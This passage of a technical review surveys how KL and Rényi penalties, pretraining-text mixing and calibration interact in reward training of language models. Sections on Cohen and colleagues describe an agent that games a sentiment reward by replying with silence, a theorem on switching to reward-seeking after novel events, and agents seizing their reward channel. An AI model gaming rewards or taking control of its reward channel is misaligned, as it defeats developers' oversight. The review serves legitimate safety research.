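Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, change the penalty instead. Where KL averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, the Rényi divergence of order α, with α above 1, averages a power of the ratio and then takes the logarithm:

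$$
D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]
$$

A few responses with very large ratios now dominate the divergence. At order 2, the three policies in the table have divergences of 6.4, 12.8 and 19.2 nats, so the more extreme exploit has the higher divergence, whereas its KL divergence was lower. As α goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. Limiting the divergence in that case caps how much training can amplify any response, which is one of the remedies in the companion post. If the ratio is capped at 100, a harmful response that the reference gives once in a million times can appear at most once in 10,000.

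Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the rise in mean reward when the reward's tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), where K sets the scale and θ can be any positive number. Values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails, but power laws such as Student's t fall outside the theorem. The table's distribution has a variance of 3, so a simpler argument shows that an order-2 budget of D limits the rise to √(3(e^D − 1)). Both bounds apply to the reward that the model trains on, and neither guarantees any true value.

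To test the penalty, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores from a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. They made the training rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. They found a similar contrast when the heavy tail came from a policy searching for token strings that fool a reward model. But they used the same weight, β = 1, for every order, and a Rényi divergence above order 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. Part of the improvement may come from the larger size of the penalty rather than its form.

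### When the reference only imitates trusted people

A cap on amplification is useful only if the reference model rarely does harm. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine a reference model trained to predict people whom the developer trusts to avoid some bad outcome. Their first example is a biased coin.

Suppose there are two actions, and the trusted person never takes the bad one, but the predictor gives it a 1% chance. The KL divergence from the person to the predictor is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so the predictor is excellent by log loss. If the rewarded model copies the predictor exactly, its divergence from the predictor is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes does what the person never does. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a model can be close to a predictor that is close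 to the person and still be far from the person. Reward training can also exploit the predictor's error, since raising the model's probability of the bad action from 1% to 100% adds only log 100, or about 4.6 nats, to its divergence from the predictor.

Their main theorem shows that an ideal predictor must make errors of this kind in new situations. The predictor, written ξ, is Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture of all computable predictors in which a program of n bits has prior weight 2⁻ⁿ. It learns from a history h that begins with the trusted people's actions. It also predicts the environment, and the theorem evaluates policies by those predictions. Let E be a kind of event that has just occurred for the first time, U a utility function with values from 0 to 1, and v any expected utility below the highest achievable one. Then some policy π achieves more than v, and its divergence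 from the predictor, in bits, satisfies

$$
\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;<\;d+K(U)+K(E)+K\bigl(v\,\xi(h)\bigr)
$$

Here K(·) is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given object. The constant d covers a small amount of extra code. The last term is the length of a program that computes the product of v and the probability that the predictor gave to the history. It is included because the search for a good policy needs this product to determine when to stop. One can choose v to make the product simple.

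The proof pairs every program in the mixture with a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the person will act as the utility-maximizing policy would. The twin is longer than the original by only as many bits as the right-hand side of the inequality, say 20. Because E has never happened before, the twin has predicted the past exactly as well as the original. After E, the twins together hold at least 2⁻²⁰ of the predictor's weight. A policy that behaves as they predict therefore diverges from the predictor by at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, whether it acts for an hour or ten years.

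This is a problem if strategies with near-maximal reward are dangerous, for example because an agent can secure maximal reward only by taking control of its reward channel. Cohen and colleagues assume such a setting and cite earlier arguments for it.

The remedies for heavy tails don't help here. The theorem already assumes bounded utility, and its proof limits the probability ratio for every sequence of actions, not just on average, so the policy's Rényi divergence of any order is within the same 20 bits. Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even when the reference is the trusted person's actual policy. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that actions that are impossible under the reference remain impossible.

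### Why more data hardly helps

The bound does not include the amount of data the predictor has. More data helps only because, once the simple events have happened, the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe, which increases K(E). Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest new event in their second month.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this growth is slower than that of every computable function that tends to infinity, even log log log t. The proof uses the event "the time is now step T", which happens once and is about as complex as the number T. Some very large numbers, such as 10 to the power 1,000, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple event that has yet to occur for the first time. The theorem applies to any recognizable event, even an unimportant one. As an example, they cite self-driving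 cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference model. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. They first tried the usual fixed penalty per unit of KL, but it no longer restrained the agent once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and with larger penalties the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a policy with a hard limit of either 10 or 20 nats of KL for the whole episode.

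The agents allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one episode. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The agent allowed 10 nats tried the same thing with moderate success.

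GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length without raising the KL budget, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. They conclude that developers should track total KL rather than KL per token.

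A budget of 10 nats lets the agent adopt behaviour that the reference shows about once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was closer to the predictor than to the people the predictor imitates, as in the coin example, but they did not measure this. The evidence comes from six runs in one environment, after they discarded a seventh that had learned poorly. Silence is also simple whether or not it maximizes reward, so the experiment did not test the theorem's claim that near-optimal policies are simple.

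### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, an imitator that keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. Suppose one model gives heads a probability of 0 and another gives it 0.03. The imitator then chooses heads with probability 0 and tails with probability 0.97. With the remaining probability of 0.03, it asks the person what to do.

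If the set contains the true model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so any KL budget measured from the imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the person. The designer can choose in advance the probability that the true model stays in the set permanently, but a higher probability requires a larger set and more questions. The questions become rare over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

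No one yet knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of networks as a possible start, but they are reluctant to endorse using one where catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble may omit a relevant hypothesis. They also concede that staying close to human behaviour limits how far a system can surpass people. In the forum discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader argues that rewards apply more widely than demonstrations, because people can reward a cure for malaria even if it involves steps no person would have taken.

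In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) do not use the KL constraint. Their agent assigns some probability to large negative rewards, although the real ones lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, it therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a human or AI mentor whenever its expected reward falls too low. They prove that its reward-maximizing part never triggers a simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. No computer can run this agent exactly, either.

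### Where the assumptions fail

Solomonoff induction stays uncertain about what it has not observed, but neural networks may not. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts in simulated robot control. The networks' predicted variance fell to nearly zero away from the demonstrations, so they were most certain where they had no data. A KL penalty toward such a reference holds the agent tightly to an arbitrary guess in new situations, and training became slow and unstable. These were small networks with few demonstrations, whereas a language model trained on trillions of tokens gives some probability to every token. With Mixtral as the reference, prolonged silence drew only a small penalty. Overconfidence could block the exploit in the theorem, but it is not a dependable safeguard.

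The theorem also shows only that a policy exists. An agent must still find it, recognize the new event and plan well afterwards. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that systems were too weak to show the full failure. The silent teacher policy was easier to discover because each additional silence increased the reward slightly.

The theorem limits the agent's total divergence from the predictor over its whole lifetime, so an agent can imitate people until something new happens and then use up the entire limit at once. Ordinary RLHF instead penalizes divergence on every response, and the penalty starts from zero with each prompt. At β = 0.1, a switch in behavior that adds 14 nats of divergence reduces the reward by 1.4. If the reward for a response is at most 1, the switch is never worthwhile. But if the switch gains an agent an extra 0.5 on every turn of a long task, the total gain exceeds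 the penalty after three turns.

The case for anchoring is therefore strongest for short tasks with bounded rewards, a substantial β and prompts like those in the reference model's training data. Anchoring also works well against gibberish, as the KL penalty on Kwa and colleagues' best adversarial string shows. A commenter in the forum thread *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that it has little effect beyond the sentence level, so a model could still write fluent paragraphs that lead up to a reward hack. This is only an intuition, but it is consistent with the theorem, in which a policy incurs a KL penalty once, when it changes course, and little further penalty as it continues.

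### What carries over to a pretraining mix

A pretraining mix has no reference model, so neither theorem applies to it directly. The heavy-tailed failure still carries over, even under the generous assumption that the text covers the rewarded prompts and matches the reference model's responses. Moving a share p of the probability to responses that almost never occur in the text raises the log loss by only −log(1 − p), however improbable those responses were. For the bottom row of the table, the increase is 0.000016 nats, about a thirtieth of the KL divergence. For the adversarial string used 1% of the time, the increase is 0.01 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 13 nats. A mix is therefore much weaker than a KL penalty against outputs that people never write. Bounding the reward still helps, because Pinsker's inequality holds for both directions of KL, but only on prompts that the text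 covers.

The argument about new situations applies more strongly to a pretraining mix than to a KL penalty. A program that predicts all existing text perfectly but starts to seek reward after an unprecedented event has the same log loss on that text as one that never seeks reward. Switching adds at least a few nats to a KL penalty, but it doesn't raise the loss on a pretraining mix until the data includes text about such events, so adding more text of the same kind doesn't penalize the switch.

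In a real network, training on human text could still influence behaviour in new situations through shared parameters, but the theorems don't show whether it does.

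## Experiments that mix pretraining text into reward training

Theory doesn't settle how much training on ordinary text changes a model's rewarded behaviour, so we need experiments. In three of the five most relevant studies, researchers mixed text from earlier training into reward training, and in the other two they mixed it into supervised fine-tuning. They tracked reward, benchmark scores and log loss, but none measured calibration or compared a model's statements with its beliefs. Two studies used TruthfulQA, but only the oldest study reports separate TruthfulQA scores after reward training.

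### The InstructGPT ablation

Ouyang and colleagues ran the oldest experiment in 2022. They put GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters through reward training with and without the pretraining mix. Those models are now obsolete, but developers still use the method, for example in the PTX loss of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. All runs used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, about 31,000 customer prompts and a KL coefficient β of 0.02. Each run lasted 256,000 episodes, with one response to one prompt per episode. The mixed runs added eight examples from GPT-3's pretraining data per episode and gave the pretraining gradient a weight γ of 27.8, which doubled the training time. With only four examples per episode, log loss on pretraining text often rose during training.

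Both arms of the comparison started from models whose supervised fine-tuning had already included 10% pretraining text, so the comparison is not strictly between training with prediction and training without it. The published scores also come from one model per size and arm, after a search over learning rates.

Mixing in pretraining text restored most of the scores that reward training had lowered. In the table's SQuADv2 test, the model answers questions about a passage and should reply "Not in background" if the passage has no answer. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. Few-shot prompts contain worked examples, unlike zero-shot prompts.

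| 175B model | GPT-3 | Reward training | Reward training with mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Reward training may have caused these losses more by changing the style of the model's answers than by changing its knowledge. The two reading tests score the overlap in words between the model's answer and the expected one. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", the answer is right but scores only about 0.4. The score fell by three points on HellaSwag, where the model only has to give the right continuation the highest probability, compared with 7 to 18 points on the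 few-shot tests in the table that need written answers. A change in style doesn't explain the drop from 80% to 65% on a test of what pronouns refer to, because that test accepts any reply containing the right name. However, it has only 104 questions.

The recovery was also much weaker without worked examples. On zero-shot DROP, the mix restored 2 of the 14 lost points. On zero-shot SQuADv2, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 45 with or without the mix, compared with 52 for GPT-3. A prompt with worked examples looks like a document to be continued, which is the kind of text the mix adds to training.

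### Varying the two coefficients

Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for the pretraining weight γ on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that values of 20 or more reversed the drops in score on SQuADv2 and DROP. Reward on held-out prompts fell somewhat as γ rose, but human ratings hardly changed. They then set γ to zero and raised the penalty weight β instead, using GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the default, the two scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, which rarely resemble a reading test with worked examples.

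Training still needed a KL penalty when pretraining text was mixed in. Raters gave poor scores to models trained with a KL coefficient (β) of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Even with the mix, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP declined in runs twice as long, starting above GPT-3's and ending slightly below.

### Truthful answers with and without the mix

TruthfulQA is more relevant to honesty, though it measures truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues ran it with three prompts. The first contains six example questions with answers, the second tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain, and the third combines the two. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

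| Prompt | Size | GPT-3 | Reward training | Reward training with mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.3B | 19.3 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| Examples | 6B | 18.6 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| Examples | 175B | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Instruction | 1.3B | 21.2 | 55.9 | 33.9 |
| Instruction | 6B | 21.2 | 18.7 | 35.0 |
| Instruction | 175B | 22.6 | 38.2 | 49.4 |
| Both | 1.3B | 21.8 | 78.9 | 24.2 |
| Both | 6B | 26.7 | 70.4 | 39.9 |
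| Both | 175B | 24.2 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

With the example prompt, adding the mix left the largest model with 87% of its gain over GPT-3, the middle one with 72% and the smallest with 28%. When uninformative true answers are also counted, the mix lowered the score in all nine rows. At 1.3 billion parameters it removed the whole gain, leaving the share of true answers within two points of GPT-3's on every prompt.

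The mixed models did better in two rows, both with the instruction alone, because the models trained without the mix declined to answer so often. At 175 billion parameters, the model without the mix gave true but uninformative replies to 50% of the questions, compared with 32% for the mixed model and 34% for GPT-3. Per hundred questions, the mixed model gave about 11 more answers that were true and informative, and about 6 more that were false. One would expect this from log loss on text whose writers seldom say that they don't know.

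The scores come from fine-tuned models rather than people. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues credit two of TruthfulQA's creators with pointing out that this automatic scoring overstated the gains from reward training. In the human ratings, reward training brought small but significant improvements over GPT-3, except in the smallest mixed model, which did slightly worse.

### Why the mix might lower truthfulness

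The obvious explanation is that mixing in pretraining data restores the distribution of human text, including common falsehoods. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the mix may make undesirable behaviour more likely where the pretraining data contain it, and suggest filtering the data.

The best support comes from CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs that differ only in a detail such as a person's name. The test compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences and reports the entropy of the choice, where 1 bit means no preference and 0 means certainty.

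| Size | GPT-3 | Reward training | Reward training with mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 0.448 | 0.355 | 0.448 |
| 6B | 0.430 | 0.361 | 0.434 |
| 175B | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

An entropy of 0.41 corresponds to a split of about 92 to 8, and 0.33 to about 94 to 6. Reward training made the splits more uneven, and mixing in pretraining text reversed this almost exactly at all three model sizes. This is the closest these studies come to measuring confidence, but the test can't measure calibration because neither sentence in a pair is the right answer.

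The effect disappeared when an instruction to be polite and unbiased came before the sentences. At 175 billion parameters, the entropy was 0.362 for GPT-3, 0.270 after reward training alone and 0.243 after reward training with pretraining text mixed in. The mixed model seems to have behaved like the original predictor when given the sentences alone, but not when an instruction came first.

This split explains only part of the TruthfulQA results. It fits the smallest mixed model's answers after a list of example questions and answers, which looks like a web page and which the model continued with popular answers. It doesn't explain why the smallest model also lost its gain when it saw only the instruction, or why the largest kept most of its gain on the examples. Adding the instruction to the examples raised the share of true answers from 28% to 44% for GPT-3 and from 76% to 94% for the largest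 model without the mix, but lowered it from 71% to 61% for the mixed model. A simple return to GPT-3's behaviour would not produce that drop.

Limited capacity could also explain these results. A small network may be unable to fit both human text and the reward model's preferences, which would account for larger models keeping more of the gain. The idea that mixing in pretraining text weakened reward training overall fits less well, because labellers liked the mixed and unmixed models about equally.

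Mixing in pretraining text may also have reduced hedging. OpenAI had told its labellers to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made the models hedge too much. Less hedging leads to more false statements even if the model has learned no more misconceptions. Some of the difference could also come from the automatic scoring, if it overstated the gains of the unmixed models most.

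Checking whether the mixed model's additional false answers match the misconceptions GPT-3 repeats could distinguish these explanations, but the published results include only totals. The return of common falsehoods is a plausible explanation for the smallest model's results. The largest model's drop on the example prompt was small, and its much larger drop on the combined prompt has no clear cause.

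### Replay compared with averaging the weights

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of limiting the damage from reward training. The researchers used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with public pretraining data. After instruction tuning, they trained it in rounds on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each, and the model trained on those. As the reward rose, scores in reading comprehension and translation fell steadily, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

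One remedy for forgetting that Lin and colleagues tested was experience replay, which here means mixing pretraining text into reward training. They added up to four times as much pretraining text as reward-training data. Another remedy was to average the model's parameters from before and after reward training, which needs no pretraining text. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting on common sense and translation, and replay was better only on reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues suggest that the sample of pretraining text was too small to cover every ability, since its 400 million tokens were about 0.03% of the pretraining data.

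They also ran PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The larger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging again gave a much better trade-off. Varying the averaging proportions by layer improved the results further. They also extended the work to Mistral-7B.

Weight averaging has no predictive objective. If it preserves abilities at least as well as replay, then retained abilities are weak evidence that the predictive objective itself has a special effect. Replay and averaging could still affect confidence differently, but the benchmarks in this study could not detect that.

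### Small amounts of text in recent models

In October 2026, Song and colleagues published a more controlled test on a much smaller model. They trained a 124-million-parameter network from scratch on 20 billion tokens, adding worked solutions to logic puzzles towards the end. They then rewarded it for solving puzzles about which person lives on which floor, and kept some worked solutions in the training data. They varied the difficulty of the puzzles and the number of worked solutions in each stage, which gave eight configurations. They ran each configuration with and without ordinary pretraining text during reward training, using two random seeds.

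Each update contained 512 of the model's own responses and only a small amount of pretraining text, at most about 500 or 2,000 tokens depending on the configuration. Training used no KL penalty. Before reward training, the log loss on held-out text was about 2.54 nats per token. Afterwards it was between 2.57 and 2.62 without the added text, and between 2.535 and 2.549 with it. In all eight configurations, the loss was lower with the text than without it, and roughly equal to its starting value.

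The added text had little effect on general ability. The average score on five general benchmarks improved in seven of the eight configurations, but no change reached 0.7 percentage points. The model usually did worse at the puzzles with the added text. Song and colleagues measured its accuracy and its coverage, which is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right, and also tested some models on larger puzzles. Only two of the 24 comparisons favoured the added text, both slightly. Log loss was thus easy to protect in this setting, but there was little loss of general ability to prevent.

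TruthfulQA is one of the five benchmarks, but its separate scores are available only for models before reward training. Those scores show how misleading the test can be. One pass of training on the puzzle solutions alone, at the higher of two learning rates, raised a model's log loss on ordinary text from 2.5 to 12.2 and lowered its score on easy science questions from 55% to 25%, about the level of random guessing among four options. But its TruthfulQA score rose from 39 to 48.

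This was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which scores the probabilities a model assigns to answers rather than answers it writes. A model that could not predict which answers people usually give would spread its probability more evenly, losing its preference for popular falsehoods along with its other preferences. That probably happened here. Worse prediction could also explain some of the TruthfulQA gain in other models trained without a predictive term, though InstructGPT's written answers were too informative for this to be the main cause there.

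A second experiment trained a model with 0.76 billion parameters using rewards for solving mathematics problems. The added text came from a curated corpus of web pages, mathematics, code and reasoning traces, similar to the data used late in the model's earlier training. The first column below gives the corpus's intended share of tokens during reward training. The mathematics and coding columns each give average accuracy over two benchmarks. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and SciQ consists of science questions.

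| Share of text | Change in log loss | MMLU | SciQ | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0 | 37.0 | 51.0 | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| 0% | +0.074 | 37.1 | 50.2 | 24.8 | 20.3 |
| 0.5% | −0.087 | 40.0 | 62.0 | 24.3 | 16.5 |
| 2% | −0.127 | 40.7 | 67.0 | 24.0 | 15.4 |
| 5% | −0.147 | 40.8 | 65.1 | 23.9 | 15.9 |

Reward training without pretraining text hardly changed the two knowledge scores. The mixed models ended well above their starting point, so they must have learned something new from the corpus, whether facts or how to answer in the required format. This kind of experiment cannot show how much of the benefit comes from preservation rather than additional training.

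Rewarding mathematics raised the coding score from 16.5 to 20.3, although the reward had nothing to do with code. Adding pretraining text removed this gain. With the added text at a share of 0.5%, removing the main code sources from the corpus raised the score from 16.5 to 18.7. Training on the corpus's code had apparently moved the model back towards writing that sort of code. The smallest InstructGPT model's loss of truthfulness may be a similar case. In both, adding pretraining text reversed an improvement on tasks unlike the reward-training prompts, which suggests that a predictive term can suppress helpful side effects of reward training as well as harmful ones.

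Song and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty could replace the pretraining text, using coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Stronger penalties reduced the rise in log loss more, but the strongest also substantially lowered mathematical accuracy. All five mixtures they compared scored higher on MMLU than any run with a penalty, while the weaker penalties were better for coding.

The penalty for each sampled token is e^u − u − 1, where u is the logarithm of the base model's probability divided by the current model's. Differentiating this with the sampled tokens held fixed, then averaging over the model's own samples, gives the gradient of a forward KL divergence for the next token. The penalty therefore pushed the model in the same direction as log loss on the base model's outputs, but only in contexts that arose while the model was solving mathematics problems. Together with the sweep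 of β on InstructGPT, this suggests that the choice of text matters more than the direction of the KL divergence.

### Replay during supervised fine-tuning

Two further studies from 2026 used no reward, but they show that mixing in pretraining text can do more than prevent forgetting. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 million tokens of target data, which was mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing in generic web text improved the models' predictions on the target data. In the best case, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss. The benefit was greatest when the target data had been rare in pretraining, and it disappeared when most of the target data had already appeared there.

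In Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, replaying instruction data during fine-tuning improved web navigation by up to 4.5%, and replaying general text improved accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

This contrasts with the logic puzzles, where added text mostly hurt the rewarded task. One possible reason is that fine-tuning repeats a small dataset many times, so other text helps prevent overfitting. In reward training, the model keeps producing new responses to learn from, so such overfitting is less of a risk. No one has tested this explanation directly.

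In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), Feng, Ghosal and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, trained them on a specialist subject such as music, and then fine-tuned them on another, such as chemistry. Some models had already seen part of the music data during pretraining. Right after the music stage, these models predicted music text no better than the others, but they forgot less of it during the chemistry stage. Replaying general text during the music stage reduced this forgetting further. The researchers measured only log loss.

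Song and colleagues' mathematics models followed a similar pattern when later training rewarded them for writing code, with no added text. The model whose mathematics training included 5% corpus text rose from 10.9% to 25.0% on a coding benchmark. A model that had seen the same corpus only before its mathematics training rose from 15.5% to 22.9%. A test taken right after the mathematics training would therefore have ranked the second model higher, even though the first scored higher after the code training.

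## Experiments on calibration with and without a KL penalty

None of the experiments with pretraining text measured calibration. Several studies of reward training did, but only one varied the KL penalty directly. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the same models with and without the penalty and measured calibration in both cases.

### The same training with and without the penalty

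Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 base models for solving competition problems from the MATH dataset. A program gave 1 for a right final answer and −1 for anything else. Their main algorithm was GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to each problem and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. Each run lasted 700 steps, with the KL penalty's coefficient β set to either 0 or 0.04.

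They then tested the models on new MATH problems, the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and SelfAware, a set of questions with no answer. A MATH problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is right. The SelfAware score is the share of questions on which the model responds that it doesn't know, as instructed in the prompt.

| Model | Training | MATH | TruthfulQA | SelfAware | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
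| 3B | None | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.372 | 0.102 |
| 3B | GRPO, no penalty | 0.610 | 0.350 | 0.249 | 0.210 |
| 3B | GRPO, KL penalty | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.351 | 0.125 |
| 7B | None | 0.498 | 0.564 | 0.512 | 0.089 |
| 7B | GRPO, no penalty | 0.724 | 0.412 | 0.353 | 0.145 |
| 7B | GRPO, KL penalty | 0.602 | 0.576 | 0.491 | 0.095 |

The KL penalty reduced the gain in mathematics by about half and prevented most of the damage elsewhere. Li and colleagues report one value per configuration, without error bars. But they repeated the comparison with two other algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, and ECE was higher without the penalty in all six cases.

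Confidence here means agreement among ten samples per TruthfulQA question, drawn at a temperature of 0.7. This measure overstates the model's confidence. A temperature of 0.7 turns a 60–40 split into 64–36, and if a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one makes up 62% of ten samples on average. The ECE values are therefore more useful for comparing models than as absolute figures.

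Li and colleagues attribute the damage to overconfidence. They show that the entropy of the model's token predictions fell to nearly zero during training without a penalty, so the model had become almost certain of each next token. On TruthfulQA, however, their figures don't show that average confidence rose. Average confidence can't exceed average accuracy by more than the ECE, so for the 3B model trained without a penalty it was at most about 0.56 (an accuracy of 0.35 plus an ECE of 0.21). The same sum for the untrained model gives an upper limit of 0.59. These bounds are approximate, because the accuracy comes from single answers and the ECE from majority answers. In all six runs without a penalty, ECE rose by less than accuracy fell, a pattern that would also appear if a model kept its old confidence and got more questions wrong. The penalty may therefore have preserved calibration mainly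 by limiting the loss of accuracy.

This also explains how such a small penalty could work. In the worked case with answers A and B, a β of 0.04 would let P(A) rise from 0.60 to above 0.99, but that calculation applies to rewarded questions. The model received no reward for its answers to TruthfulQA, so the penalty only had to limit a side effect of training on mathematics. Li and colleagues do not report ECE on the mathematics problems, where the theory predicts that the same penalty would have little effect.

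### Learning only from right answers or only from wrong ones

To find the source of the damage, Li and colleagues trained the 3B model with two versions of GRPO. One used only the correct responses, which scored above the group's average, and the other used only the incorrect ones.

| Responses used | KL penalty | MATH | TruthfulQA | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right only | No | 0.50 | 0.379 | 0.190 |
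| Right only | Yes | 0.45 | 0.470 | 0.142 |
| Wrong only | No | 0.29 | 0.310 | 0.242 |
| Wrong only | Yes | 0.40 | 0.420 | 0.171 |
| Both | No | 0.61 | 0.350 | 0.210 |
| Both | Yes | 0.51 | 0.480 | 0.125 |

They propose separate mechanisms for overconfidence and underconfidence. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. If a model makes an error halfway through a solution and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the error too. They argue that this teaches the model to be confident in bad reasoning. When the final answer is wrong, training lowers the probability of every token, including correct steps and ordinary grammatical English. They describe the result as forgetting, which leaves the model unsure even of its correct answers. A KL penalty gives each token a separate signal, so it can resist changes that the reward applies to all tokens alike.

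The results for wrong answers support the claim about forgetting. Without a penalty, the model's MATH score fell from 0.41 to 0.29, below its score before training. With the penalty, it was 0.40. The results fit the claim about underconfidence less well. If an ECE of 0.242 came entirely from underconfidence, a model with an accuracy of 0.31 would have an average confidence of about 0.07. But confidence can't be below 0.10 with ten samples, because the most common answer must appear at least once, so at least some of this model's calibration error was probably overconfidence.

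The experiment also doesn't test whether flawed steps in correct solutions cause the problem. That would require grading the steps, for example by training only on right answers with sound reasoning and checking whether TruthfulQA scores still fell.

### A penalty that relaxes where the model is confident

The ordinary penalty on a token grows without limit as the reference model's probability for it approaches zero. Li and colleagues argue that this blocks useful new reasoning, which often starts with a token that the base model would rarely choose. Their method, CARE-RFT, compares the model with a mixture of itself and the reference:

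$$
D_{\alpha}=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\alpha\,\pi(y)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}
$$

y is a possible next token, and α is the model's own share of the mixture. At α = 0, this is the ordinary KL penalty. The experiments mostly used α = 0.8. With that setting, if a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the skewed log-ratio is 0.22 instead of 6.2, because the model's new probability makes up most of the mixture. The skewed log-ratio can never exceed log(1/α), which is also about 0.22 at α = 0.8.

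The table gives the MATH score followed by the ECE on TruthfulQA.

| Model and algorithm | No penalty | KL penalty | Skewed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 0.610 / 0.210 | 0.510 / 0.125 | 0.600 / 0.132 |
| 3B, DAPO | 0.660 / 0.240 | 0.570 / 0.129 | 0.642 / 0.134 |
| 3B, GSPO | 0.701 / 0.260 | 0.590 / 0.131 | 0.693 / 0.139 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.724 / 0.145 | 0.602 / 0.095 | 0.699 / 0.086 |
| 7B, DAPO | 0.761 / 0.151 | 0.641 / 0.090 | 0.740 / 0.099 |
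| 7B, GSPO | 0.798 / 0.149 | 0.673 / 0.088 | 0.776 / 0.101 |

The skewed penalty kept 89% to 97% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 46% to 64% for the ordinary penalty. ECE was nearly the same under both. TruthfulQA scores were lower with the skewed penalty in every case, by at most two percentage points.

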